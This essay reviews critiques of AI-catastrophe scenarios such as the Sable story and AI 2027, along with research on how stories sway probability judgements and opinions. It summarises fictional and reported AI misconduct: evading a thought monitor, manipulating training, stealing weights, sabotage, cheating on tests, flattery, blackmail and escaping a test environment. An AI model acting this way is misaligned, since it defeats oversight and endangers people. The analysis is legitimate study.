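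The supplement also cites real cases of misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", such as models that cheated on coding tasks, flattered users into delusion, or blackmailed someone in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating, flattery and blackmail are very human. Collier makes a similar point about Sydney, the Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and adds that current methods have largely eliminated such open hostility. These are fair objections to the word "alien", but a superintelligence with the vices of an ambitious human could still be dangerous. The objections weaken the title's near-certainty more than the claim of serious risk.

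### The missing premise about speed

Collier's main criticism is of line 6. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because any system tested before AI is powerful enough to kill us is a different kind of system. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose faults often appear only when nobody can reach it. Collier argues that the one-attempt claim depends on AI advancing very quickly from subhuman to superhuman, and that the book states this premise in two sentences of the introduction without defending it. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from each system before they build the next.

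Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and one of the alternative stories in MIRI's *Why did you pick this setup?* suggests how this could be so. In that story, AI spreads slowly through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears. Things are mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday, when the world passes the point at which AI systems could push humanity aside if they worked together. Even with such slow progress, there is still a first time when failure would be fatal.

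But the existence of such a point doesn't show that developers will fail when they reach it. If progress is gradual, the last system that can't defeat us would closely resemble the first one that can, so methods that worked on the weaker system would have a decent chance of working on the stronger one. Kraus can't find a clear explanation of why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sharp break between the two. Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody can easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. The pessimists' best answer is that a system near the threshold would have a new reason to hide its goals, because rebellion might succeed, but this premise about deception needs its own evidence.

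Collier also questions how much the conclusion depends on line 1. Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, so his original reason can't have been that developers grow AI systems. Two different arguments can support the same conclusion, but it is reasonable to ask what evidence would have changed his mind.

### The story of Sable

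Three chapters tell how an AI system called Sable takes over the world. Sable becomes much cleverer when it runs on more chips. Its developer, Galvanic, tests it by running it on all the company's chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. A smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts about self-improvement, but Sable develops a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise, and decides to escape. It manipulates its own training so that the weaker model Galvanic sells to the public inherits its plans. Copies of that model steal Sable's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and secretly run it on computers they rent with stolen cryptocurrency.

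Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the electricity on. It releases a virus that causes a mild cold and, a month later, an average of twelve different cancers. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and let AI do the work of those who are sick or dead. Sable uses that computing power to make itself superintelligent, and then no longer needs anybody. It either kills the remaining humans or builds so many factories that their waste heat boils the oceans.

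Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, disliked Yudkowsky and Soares's story. In Astral Codex Ten, he objected most to the AI's sudden jump in ability from running on more chips, which he saw as an extra assumption that turns a world of many gradually improving AI systems into one where a single system becomes dangerous overnight. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares should argue for such a jump if they think it is likely, and otherwise leave it out of the story. He also thought the hacking and bioweapons were a response to critics from 2005, who assumed that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI system to the internet or give it factories, whereas companies now do such things without being tricked.

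Kraus reads the story as a list of opportunities to stop Sable. Galvanic could have taken the strange new way of thinking as a warning, protected the weights better, or used cheap models to read everything Sable wrote. Biological laboratories could have had better security. Kraus also finds it implausible that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting AI, or that a company would do no real safety testing on a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

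MIRI's *Resources for Part II* says that the story about Sable isn't a prediction. It says that any single path becomes very unlikely after a few choices, but that almost all paths end in the same place. We can be sure that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves, but only because people have watched such programs win thousands of games. One story can't show where most paths lead. MIRI suggests that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but if the same people wrote all of them, they would mostly show what those people expect.

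MIRI invites unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which things go well. It expects such stories to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak, and says that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case". The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is already a detailed story in which things go well. Whether it makes alignment unrealistically easy depends on how closely training resembles evolution, and on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems.

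Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or what will happen before anyone builds one, but also that it is far too early for sceptics to claim they have won the argument. Harms shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism but doesn't expect their book to convey it in full, because that pessimism came from years of failing to find solutions. Harms thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book is making a mistake.

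## The objection that stories weaken rigour

Harms worries that one short book could make readers more pessimistic than its arguments justify. Some critics think stories about AI usually have this effect, because readers mistake a coherent story for a likely one.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the objection in its most general form. The writer, who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences, accepts that stories can help people understand evidence but denies that they are evidence. In a narrative argument, each event leads naturally to the next, until the reader thinks the outcome probable or even inevitable. That conclusion is justified only if causes in the real world work as they do in the story, and the story can't show that they do. Somebody else could write a story that ends differently. The writer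 had even read the alchemist parable as supporting the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares meant. The writer also thinks the forecasting models published with *AI 2027* are faulty, doubts that many readers have looked at them closely, and concludes that the scenario rests almost entirely on its story.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus examines that scenario in much more detail. He describes it as a thriller made to look like science, and the novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify its literary techniques. For example, the story moves from the technology to a briefing for the President, so readers hear from politicians that Agent-3 works instead of learning how anyone built it. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because datacentres produce training data day and night, but Marcus points out that nobody knows how to produce and check such data for a question like how a 30% tariff would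 affect the world economy. He mostly approves of the team's aim, which he takes to be scaring people into action, but he wishes people took the scenario less seriously.

If these critics are right, a story gives readers no reason to be more worried. But their objection combines several complaints, and a story can be open to just one of them.

### Detail raises belief and lowers probability

Every future in which spies steal an AI model and AI then takes over is also a future in which AI takes over. The longer description therefore can't be more probable than the shorter one. People often judge it more probable anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

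The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasts suffer from it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982, they asked 245 Canadian undergraduates how likely various events were in 1983. That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group judged an event alone, and the other half judged the same event together with a possible cause. Everyone chose from a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average answers (geometric means) were:

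| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The students answered the flood question and the forecasters answered the other two. The forecasters did no better than the students, although many forecasters had used scenarios in their work. Their estimate was more than three times as high when the invasion was included.

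Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be *if* the cause happened, and that this higher number pulls up their estimate for the two together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 30% chance that Chinese spies steal an American model and the two countries then race. Suppose also that AI takes over 10% of the time if this happens and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of theft, race and takeover is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The chance of a takeover by any route is

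0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.065

or 6.5%. A reader absorbed in the story is thinking about a world where the theft has already happened, so 10% will feel about right. As an estimate for the whole story, that is more than three times too high.

Similarly, adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction, now under police investigation, and asked students to rank four possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% in another group, which was given the same statement with the added detail that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The motive excludes murders for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raised estimates most when it was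 reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and not obvious. Scenario writers look for such motives when they explain why a committee would keep using a system that it suspects of sabotage.

These experiments show that at least one average in each pair was wrong, but not which one. The forecasters who judged the diplomatic break alone may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the scenario reminded the other group of something important. Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of judging probability. *AI 2027* could therefore improve the estimate of someone who had never imagined how AI might take over, or it could push that estimate much too high.

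One precaution is to think in frequencies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues, as Collins discusses in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, that many such errors disappear when people count cases instead of judging a probability. With the invented numbers above, 65 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a takeover, and 30 of those 65 also contain the theft and the race. Picturing it this way makes people less likely to mistake the smaller group for the larger one. Yudkowsky's simpler advice in *Conjunction Fallacy* is to notice how many details your favourite futurist adds.

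Marcus thinks the probability of the story in *AI 2027* is practically zero. He supposes that the darker ending requires eight unlikely events, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent, so the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. This is the multiple-stage fallacy, the opposite error, because a breakthrough in automating research would make several of the later events more likely at once. If such a breakthrough had a 5% chance, and each of the eight events had an 80% chance if it happened, the chance of all eight would be about 0.8%. That is about 200 million times Marcus's figure, even though each event could still have a 5% chance overall.

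A catastrophe could happen without most of the eight, so neither figure is its probability. Lifland already accepts that the exact story is very unlikely, so its improbability is a problem only for a reader who expects events to follow the story.

### Good stories and fictional evidence

Writers also have a reason to prefer exciting futures, and Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) calls the resulting distortion "good-story bias". People get many of their ideas about the future from films, television and novels, so entertaining futures feel familiar and therefore realistic. Many films show heroes fighting off robot warriors, but hardly any show humanity going extinct without warning, which may be much more probable.

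Bostrom's remedy is to lower our confidence in dramatic futures and raise it in boring ones. He thought this might increase the total probability of existential catastrophe, since people neglect catastrophes that don't make good films. However, the boring futures also include ones in which AI systems remain useful products and nothing terrible happens. We therefore can't infer from good-story bias whether people worry too much or too little about AI. The bias better supports giving more weight to Christiano's gradual loss of control, relative to a scenario with a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote.

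Honest writers can't remove the bias entirely, because people are more likely to share an exciting scenario than a dull one. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a video about *AI 2027*. According to Torres Latorre, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisation said it chose the subject partly because "it's a story, so people are compelled to keep watching". If a hundred forecasters each wrote down the future they thought most likely, the public would probably hear about the most frightening few.

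Readers can then make a further mistake, which Yudkowsky described in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people would ask if that wasn't what caused the nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They used the film like a historical precedent, as if the war had happened on another planet, even though they didn't believe the film was a prophecy.

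Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. Somebody had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities as if he were real. The novel showed only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps because he expected such a future and perhaps because it suited the plot.

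A novelist also has to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can keep several possibilities open. Yudkowsky parodies this difference with a hero who creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

The same distinction applies to scenarios. It is reasonable to cite *AI 2027* to show that some well-informed forecasters think a company might ignore evidence of sabotage, but not to show that companies do, because the committee that ignores it in the scenario is fictional. How much weight the forecasters' opinion deserves depends on their record, which is better on technology than on politics, and this is a prediction about politics. Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable likewise describes what they think could happen, and their reasons are elsewhere in the book.

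### The likeliest path may be untypical

Even if Kokotajlo correctly picks the most likely next event every time, the resulting history could be a strange one.

Suppose each month has a 10% chance of a major surprise, such as a war, a serious accident or a sudden ban. A writer who always chooses the most likely event for each month will produce a thirty-month story with no surprises. That is the single most likely history, but its probability is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and the average number of surprises in thirty months is three. The story would therefore mislead readers about what the period would be like.

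Harms has said that the smooth course of *AI 2027* is unrepresentative because it leaves out surprises. These could change the ending in either direction. A serious accident might lead governments to stop development, while a war might lead them to remove the few restrictions they had. A reader who plans only for the smooth version will be badly prepared for either.

Marcus complains that AI 2027 contains no serious analysis of alternatives. Its two endings share one history until October 2027, so the second doesn't cover surprises before then. A varied collection of scenarios would do better, especially if the writers sometimes included unlikely events. For example, they could roll dice for each month to decide whether a surprise occurs, and ask people with different views to write what follows.

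### When another story ends differently

Physicists also face imaginary cases that lead to opposite conclusions. Norton gives several examples in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, including one about a helicopter.

A rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v* produces a lift of *mv*. If we double its radius, it sweeps four times the area. If we also halve its speed, it pushes 2*m* of air per second at speed *v*/2, and the lift is still *mv*. If we could repeat this forever, we would end up with an infinitely large rotor that holds up a helicopter without turning. But suppose we start with a small rotor at rest, which produces no lift. Doubling its size makes no difference, so an infinitely large rotor at rest should produce no lift either.

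Norton thinks thought experiments can still be useful despite such conflicts. He holds that every thought experiment is a disguised argument. Its premises come from what we already know about the world, and it justifies its conclusion only as well as the same argument would if stated plainly. When two thought experiments conflict, at least one has a false premise or a bad step, and we should look for it. Both rotor stories assume that whatever stays true through every doubling is still true after infinitely many, and we can't rely on that assumption because it leads to contradictory answers.

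The two endings of *AI 2027* also depend on assumptions that people can look for evidence about. The race ending requires fear of China to outweigh strong but inconclusive evidence of sabotage. The slowdown ending requires a company to stop in time, and investigators to catch a system in a lie when it is better at AI research than they are. Having two endings makes this easier, because the reader can see which assumptions have to change for humanity to survive.

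In the physics example, the rotor either produces lift or it doesn't, but "AI could destroy humanity" and "humanity could survive AI" can both be true. A story that ends well therefore doesn't refute a story meant only to show that a catastrophe could happen. It does count against the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, provided that the steps to the happy ending are really possible.

In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, Gendler (1998) disputes Norton's view that an argument can always replace a thought experiment. Her example is Galileo's case against the theory that heavier bodies fall faster. If a musket ball is tied to a cannonball, the theory implies that the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone, because the lighter ball holds the heavier one back, but also that it should fall faster, because the pair weighs more. Gendler argues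 that reasoning about particular imaginary objects can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information could not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thought Experiments* reports another objection to Norton. Scientists can also restate any real experiment as an argument, but nobody thinks this makes the experiment unnecessary. Many philosophers now think people follow a thought experiment by building a mental model of the situation and seeing what happens when they change it, which is different from deriving one sentence from another.

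If Gendler is right, a scenario may teach its writer or reader something that a list of premises would not. The *AI 2027* team reported noticing new questions when they wrote the whole story out. But imagination depends on experience. We trust our sense of what would happen to the two balls because we have spent our lives handling solid objects. People have also seen many committees under pressure, so imagining how one would vote may be informative. Imagining what Agent-4 would want is much less informative, because nobody has met anything like it. Gendler's view therefore supports the human parts of a scenario more than the parts about superhuman AI.

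### Models that decorate a story

The January 2026 post also criticises the numbers that people attach to stories. Its writer reports a local saying that a skilled user of Excel can justify any decision. When the city considers a new railway, politicians who support it forecast many passengers, and those who oppose it forecast few. Both sides add a story about the city's future, and residents who know nothing about traffic modelling can't find the faults in either forecast. The writer advises laypeople to be strongly sceptical of any predictive model without an academic consensus behind it.

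Torres Latorre also objects that *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's data on time horizons while mostly ignoring METR's heavy caveats. Another of Torres Latorre's objections is that people who invent a probability for something implausible tend to say 1% instead of 0.001%, because they are used to thinking in percentages. If so, an invented number can be a thousand times too high and still look reasonable.

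A commenter replied that the post's own case against the models consisted of links to two blog posts, which is hardly an academic consensus either. The post's writer answered that academics had barely discussed *AI 2027*, and took the model's lack of wider adoption as a sign that scientists didn't consider it a solid foundation. Low adoption is weak evidence about a model that was less than a year old. Titotal's criticism of the growth curve is much stronger because it identifies a particular fault.

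The complaint about unearned authority is still partly justified. Marcus noticed that the supplement on timelines was more cautious than the story. Only one of the supplement's three forecasts for superhuman programming put the chance of its arrival by 2027 as high as 50%. The team's June 2025 revision moved the model's dates later, but the dates in the story stayed the same. The story's dates evidently didn't depend very closely on the model, so anyone who believed them because there was a model behind them had misunderstood where they came from.

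A writer can avoid this by saying which parts of a story a model supports and which come from the writer's judgement. Publishing both railway forecasts side by side, with their assumptions, would help. Residents might then see that nearly all the disagreement was about how many drivers would switch to trains, and ask for evidence about that.

### Climate storylines

Some climate scientists use stories because they don't trust the probabilities they get from their models. Climate models share many of the same errors, so most of them could agree on how rainfall will change in a region and still be wrong. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) recommend describing a past event, or a plausible future one, as a sequence in which every step is consistent with physics. They assign the sequence no probability in advance, so they don't regard it as a prediction. They admit that such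 storylines can look anecdotal and unscientific.

One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and two days later a warm front arrived with a narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melting snow flooded two valleys, and mud blocked roads and a tunnel. The weather models missed the event because they couldn't represent a very local circulation of air. Researchers can ask what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. Warmer air would bring more moisture. In winter, frozen ground would absorb less water, but colder snow would be harder to melt. Engineers can learn from this what a tunnel might have to withstand, although not how often.

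New York's experience with Hurricane Sandy suggests that such stories can be useful. Official reports had warned since 1995 that a storm could flood the subway, but in 2009 the city opened a new station that cost about $550 million and had no substantial flood protection. Sandy flooded the station, which took five years to reopen. Later studies, however, had described how particular storms would flood the system, and the transit authority removed electrical equipment from the tunnels most at risk before Sandy arrived. Most of the subway was running again within about a week, instead of the month it might otherwise have taken.

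Shepherd and colleagues use the case to argue that people underestimate dangers they haven't experienced, even when they have accurate figures, and that a concrete story helps correct this. Tversky and Kahneman's results point to the opposite danger, but both can be right, since a vivid story could replace an underestimate with an overestimate. Climate scientists partly avoid overestimates because they don't ask anyone to judge a storyline's probability by how convincing it is.

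*Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, 2024) reports that climate researchers increasingly recognise the storyline method. A World Climate Research Programme workshop report (WCRP, 2019) describes storylines as conditional on a set of assumptions and built from causal arguments. Someone could write about AI in the same way, arguing for example that if training rewards success more reliably than honesty, and if nobody can read a system's reasoning, a certain kind of failure could follow. Security staff could test their defences against the theft of Agent-2 without deciding how likely it is.

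An AI storyline can have the same format as a climate storyline without having the same support. Climate scientists can check each step of a storyline against well-tested physics. Parts of *AI 2027* allow a similar check, such as the calculation of how quickly thieves could copy a model. But most of the catastrophe depends on what goals a superhuman system would have after training, and no comparable science exists for predicting those goals.

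### Vague and reassuring futures

Marcus's criticism of *AI 2027* also illustrates why its writers wanted to be specific. Because the scenario has dates, he could identify the first step he doubted. He saw only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he expected such systems to remain buggy demonstrations for years. METR's findings at Anthropic in 2026 show that the second prediction was wrong. If the team had written only that AI would one day transform research, he would have had no date to dispute, and nobody could have learned from the disagreement.

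People who expect things to go well also rely on stories, although theirs are often shorter. "People will notice the danger and switch it off" is a story in which somebody detects the problem, the right people believe them, and the switch works. "AI will turn out like earlier technologies" compares AI with a history the speaker has selected. These stories may seem less speculative than *AI 2027* because they leave out the details a critic could question.

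Tversky and Kahneman describe how people who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to favour the success of a plan over its failure. Success is easy to imagine because it follows one sequence of likely steps, whereas failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed if the earlier ones did, has only about a 60% chance of working. Readers may therefore be too ready to believe in Sable's plan for taking over the world, and in a safety team's plan for catching Agent-4 and training a trustworthy replacement.

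The January 2026 post treats the absence of strong evidence as a reason not to take drastic action on AI. Its writer uses "evidence" to mean rigorous studies that other researchers have examined and, ideally, repeated. A commenter objected that keeping things as they are is also a decision, which people have to make with whatever evidence they have. If one investment will very probably return 1–2% and another 0–10%, the first is more certain, but the second may well have the higher expected return. The writer replied that the real alternative to spending money on AI is spending it on a cause with proven benefits, and that highly uncertain arguments could support funding almost anything.

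Both have a point. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the expected benefit smaller. But people who choose the most impressive of many uncertain estimates will usually choose one that is too high, just as they are more likely to hear about the most exciting scenarios. The commenter accepted that advocates of work on AI risk often don't lower their estimates enough to correct for this. How much to lower them is a question about numbers, and calling one side's scenarios "stories" doesn't answer it.

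### Which complaints apply to every story

Even a careful writer can't avoid some of these problems. A single story follows one path and has to settle details its writer is unsure about. Tversky and Kahneman's results also suggest that readers will often find those details persuasive even when the writer warns them that the exact story is improbable. The writer can help by giving a separate probability for the catastrophe by any route and by publishing other stories in which different things happen.

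The other problems are avoidable. Writers can avoid choosing the most dramatic events or crediting a model for a story that came mostly from intuition, and readers can avoid citing an imaginary committee as evidence about real ones. The objection that another story could end differently does little to weaken the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it is a serious problem for the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, which requires almost every other story to end the same way.

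## Experiments on what persuades people

Experiments can test critics' claim that stories make readers too worried about AI. Researchers have measured how arguments, talks, headlines and stories change people's opinions. These studies measure whether something persuades people, not whether it should, because people can accept invalid arguments and reject sound ones. The results are relevant to the critics' objection only if stories move people further than the evidence in them justifies.

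### How far arguments move people

The simplest method is to ask people for a probability, show them an argument, and ask again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers, describes four informal polls that did this in 2024. They included about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest poll. Before and after reading one of eleven arguments, participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

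The answer format seems to have affected people's estimates a great deal. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and others chose a range such as 5–25%. Those with a slider changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose a range gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal.

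AI Impacts included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* noted that people are often confused about probability. For example, some people told that a group is 70% engineers and 30% lawyers say that a person picked at random is equally likely to be either. The commenter also expected discussion to make a big difference. These participants only read a text, whereas the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises could challenge each other.

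In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Participants in the first poll who had expected better arguments could reasonably have lowered their estimates. Otherwise the drop looks irrational, since someone who reads an argument and a good reply to it should usually end up about where they started.

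The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. People were told that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, such as 5%. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many of them may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure, as one reader pointed out. That would be a sensible response to learning that experts are less worried than you are.

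### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports larger shifts. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

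That increase sounds bigger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The shifts depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
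| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The survey doesn't show whether newcomers changed their estimates the most because they had the most to learn or because they were the least able to spot a weak argument. Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. But people who had been confidently misled would show the same pattern.

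The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them gave an initial estimate of 40–60% or higher, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. No control group heard a different talk, so some of the shift could come from a wish to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the two people reporting the results. Another 40 people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second, so any change in their views is unknown.

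Reading can have a similar effect to a talk, at least on some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's impact on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the opinion closest to the argument for catastrophe. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written either with human-like language, such as references to how models "think", or without it. The wording made little difference to their opinions, which is some evidence that people respond more to content than to this feature of style.

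### Messages for campaigns

Campaigners often want to know what message will make people act. This is a different question from what will change their beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw a typical message about three times. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18–24.

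This method ranks the 18 messages but doesn't measure whether any of them persuaded people. Someone could also be convinced that AI may cause extinction and still think a message about jobs is a better reason to sign a petition.

The test doesn't suggest that stories always persuade, either. One of the mental health messages was a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." This message performed so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme.

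A longer, true story did better in focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which people recorded their reactions while listening to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable effect on how plausible people found catastrophic risks.

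There was no control group, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But even a large effect would not support the complaint about stories, which is that they make people worry more even though the events in them are invented. A model's actual escape from its test environment is evidence that models can escape, so people who learn about it have a good reason to worry more.

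### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

The Distraction Argument depends on the assumption that talk of existential risk turns attention away from AI's current harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain across three experiments. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none.

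Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

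This evidence is much better than the examples people usually give on either side, because it comes from large samples with random assignment. However, it covers only a few headlines and opinions measured immediately afterwards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that the evidence leaves open whether concern about existential risk distracts institutions. A government has limited money and legislative time, so it could neglect current harms even if every voter remained worried about them.

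### Stories compared with statistics and arguments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that compares a story with a numbered argument, or with statistics, about the same risk of AI takeover or human extinction, though some studies come close.

In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short text about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, one version followed a single victim and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both kinds made people more concerned, but the versions with a victim did so significantly more, apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling text was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one about a hypothetical future event, since the others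 drew on news reports.

So an invented case can persuade people at least as well as real ones. But the researchers measured how concerned people were, which isn't the same as how likely they thought the harm was. A reader who learns what it is like to be poisoned may reasonably care more about preventing it without thinking it any more likely.

In a pilot study in early 2025, Noah C. Wilson compared four texts about catastrophic risk, with 25 readers each: a summary of expert opinion, an argument from instrumental convergence, an analogy about an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about gradually losing control to AI. The story increased concern the most, with an average score of 1.88, and the argument increased it the least, with 1.24. If all four texts worked equally well, differences this large would still occur by chance about 18% of the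 time. Wilson also asked readers only afterwards whether the text had made them more concerned, which invites them to say yes, and a fifth of the readers were friends and family.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar experiment on 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Each expert was randomly given one of four texts: an argument by Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their views shifted only slightly, with no significant difference between the texts. They found Russell's argument the most convincing, and one respondent complained about "the usual dramatic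 narrativization of events".

Neither study was big enough to settle much. With about 25 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations between two texts, which is a very large effect for a few minutes' reading. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. The texts also made different points, so even if Wilson's story were clearly more persuasive, that wouldn't show that its form was the reason.

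Research on other subjects has used much larger samples, but the results are mixed. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of studies on health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about the environment raised both intentions and perceived risk. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found that stories had only a small effect overall (a correlation of 0.063) and that printed stories had no significant effect.

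If stories about AI work like stories about health, they may make people more willing to act but change their beliefs less than statistics would. That would be a milder problem than the one critics describe. If they work like stories about the environment, they will also make the risk seem greater. Unlike for health and the environment, there are no statistics on past AI catastrophes, so the alternative to a story would usually be an argument or a forecast.

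### Testing whether stories persuade too much

An experiment on whether stories persuade people has to separate a story's effect from the effect of any information in it. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, everyone read the same statistics about vitamin B-12 injections, and some people also read an anecdote. A positive anecdote made no difference, but people who read a negative one were more likely to discount the statistics. Their reaction was probably excessive, because one more failure tells you very little if you already know how often the treatment fails.

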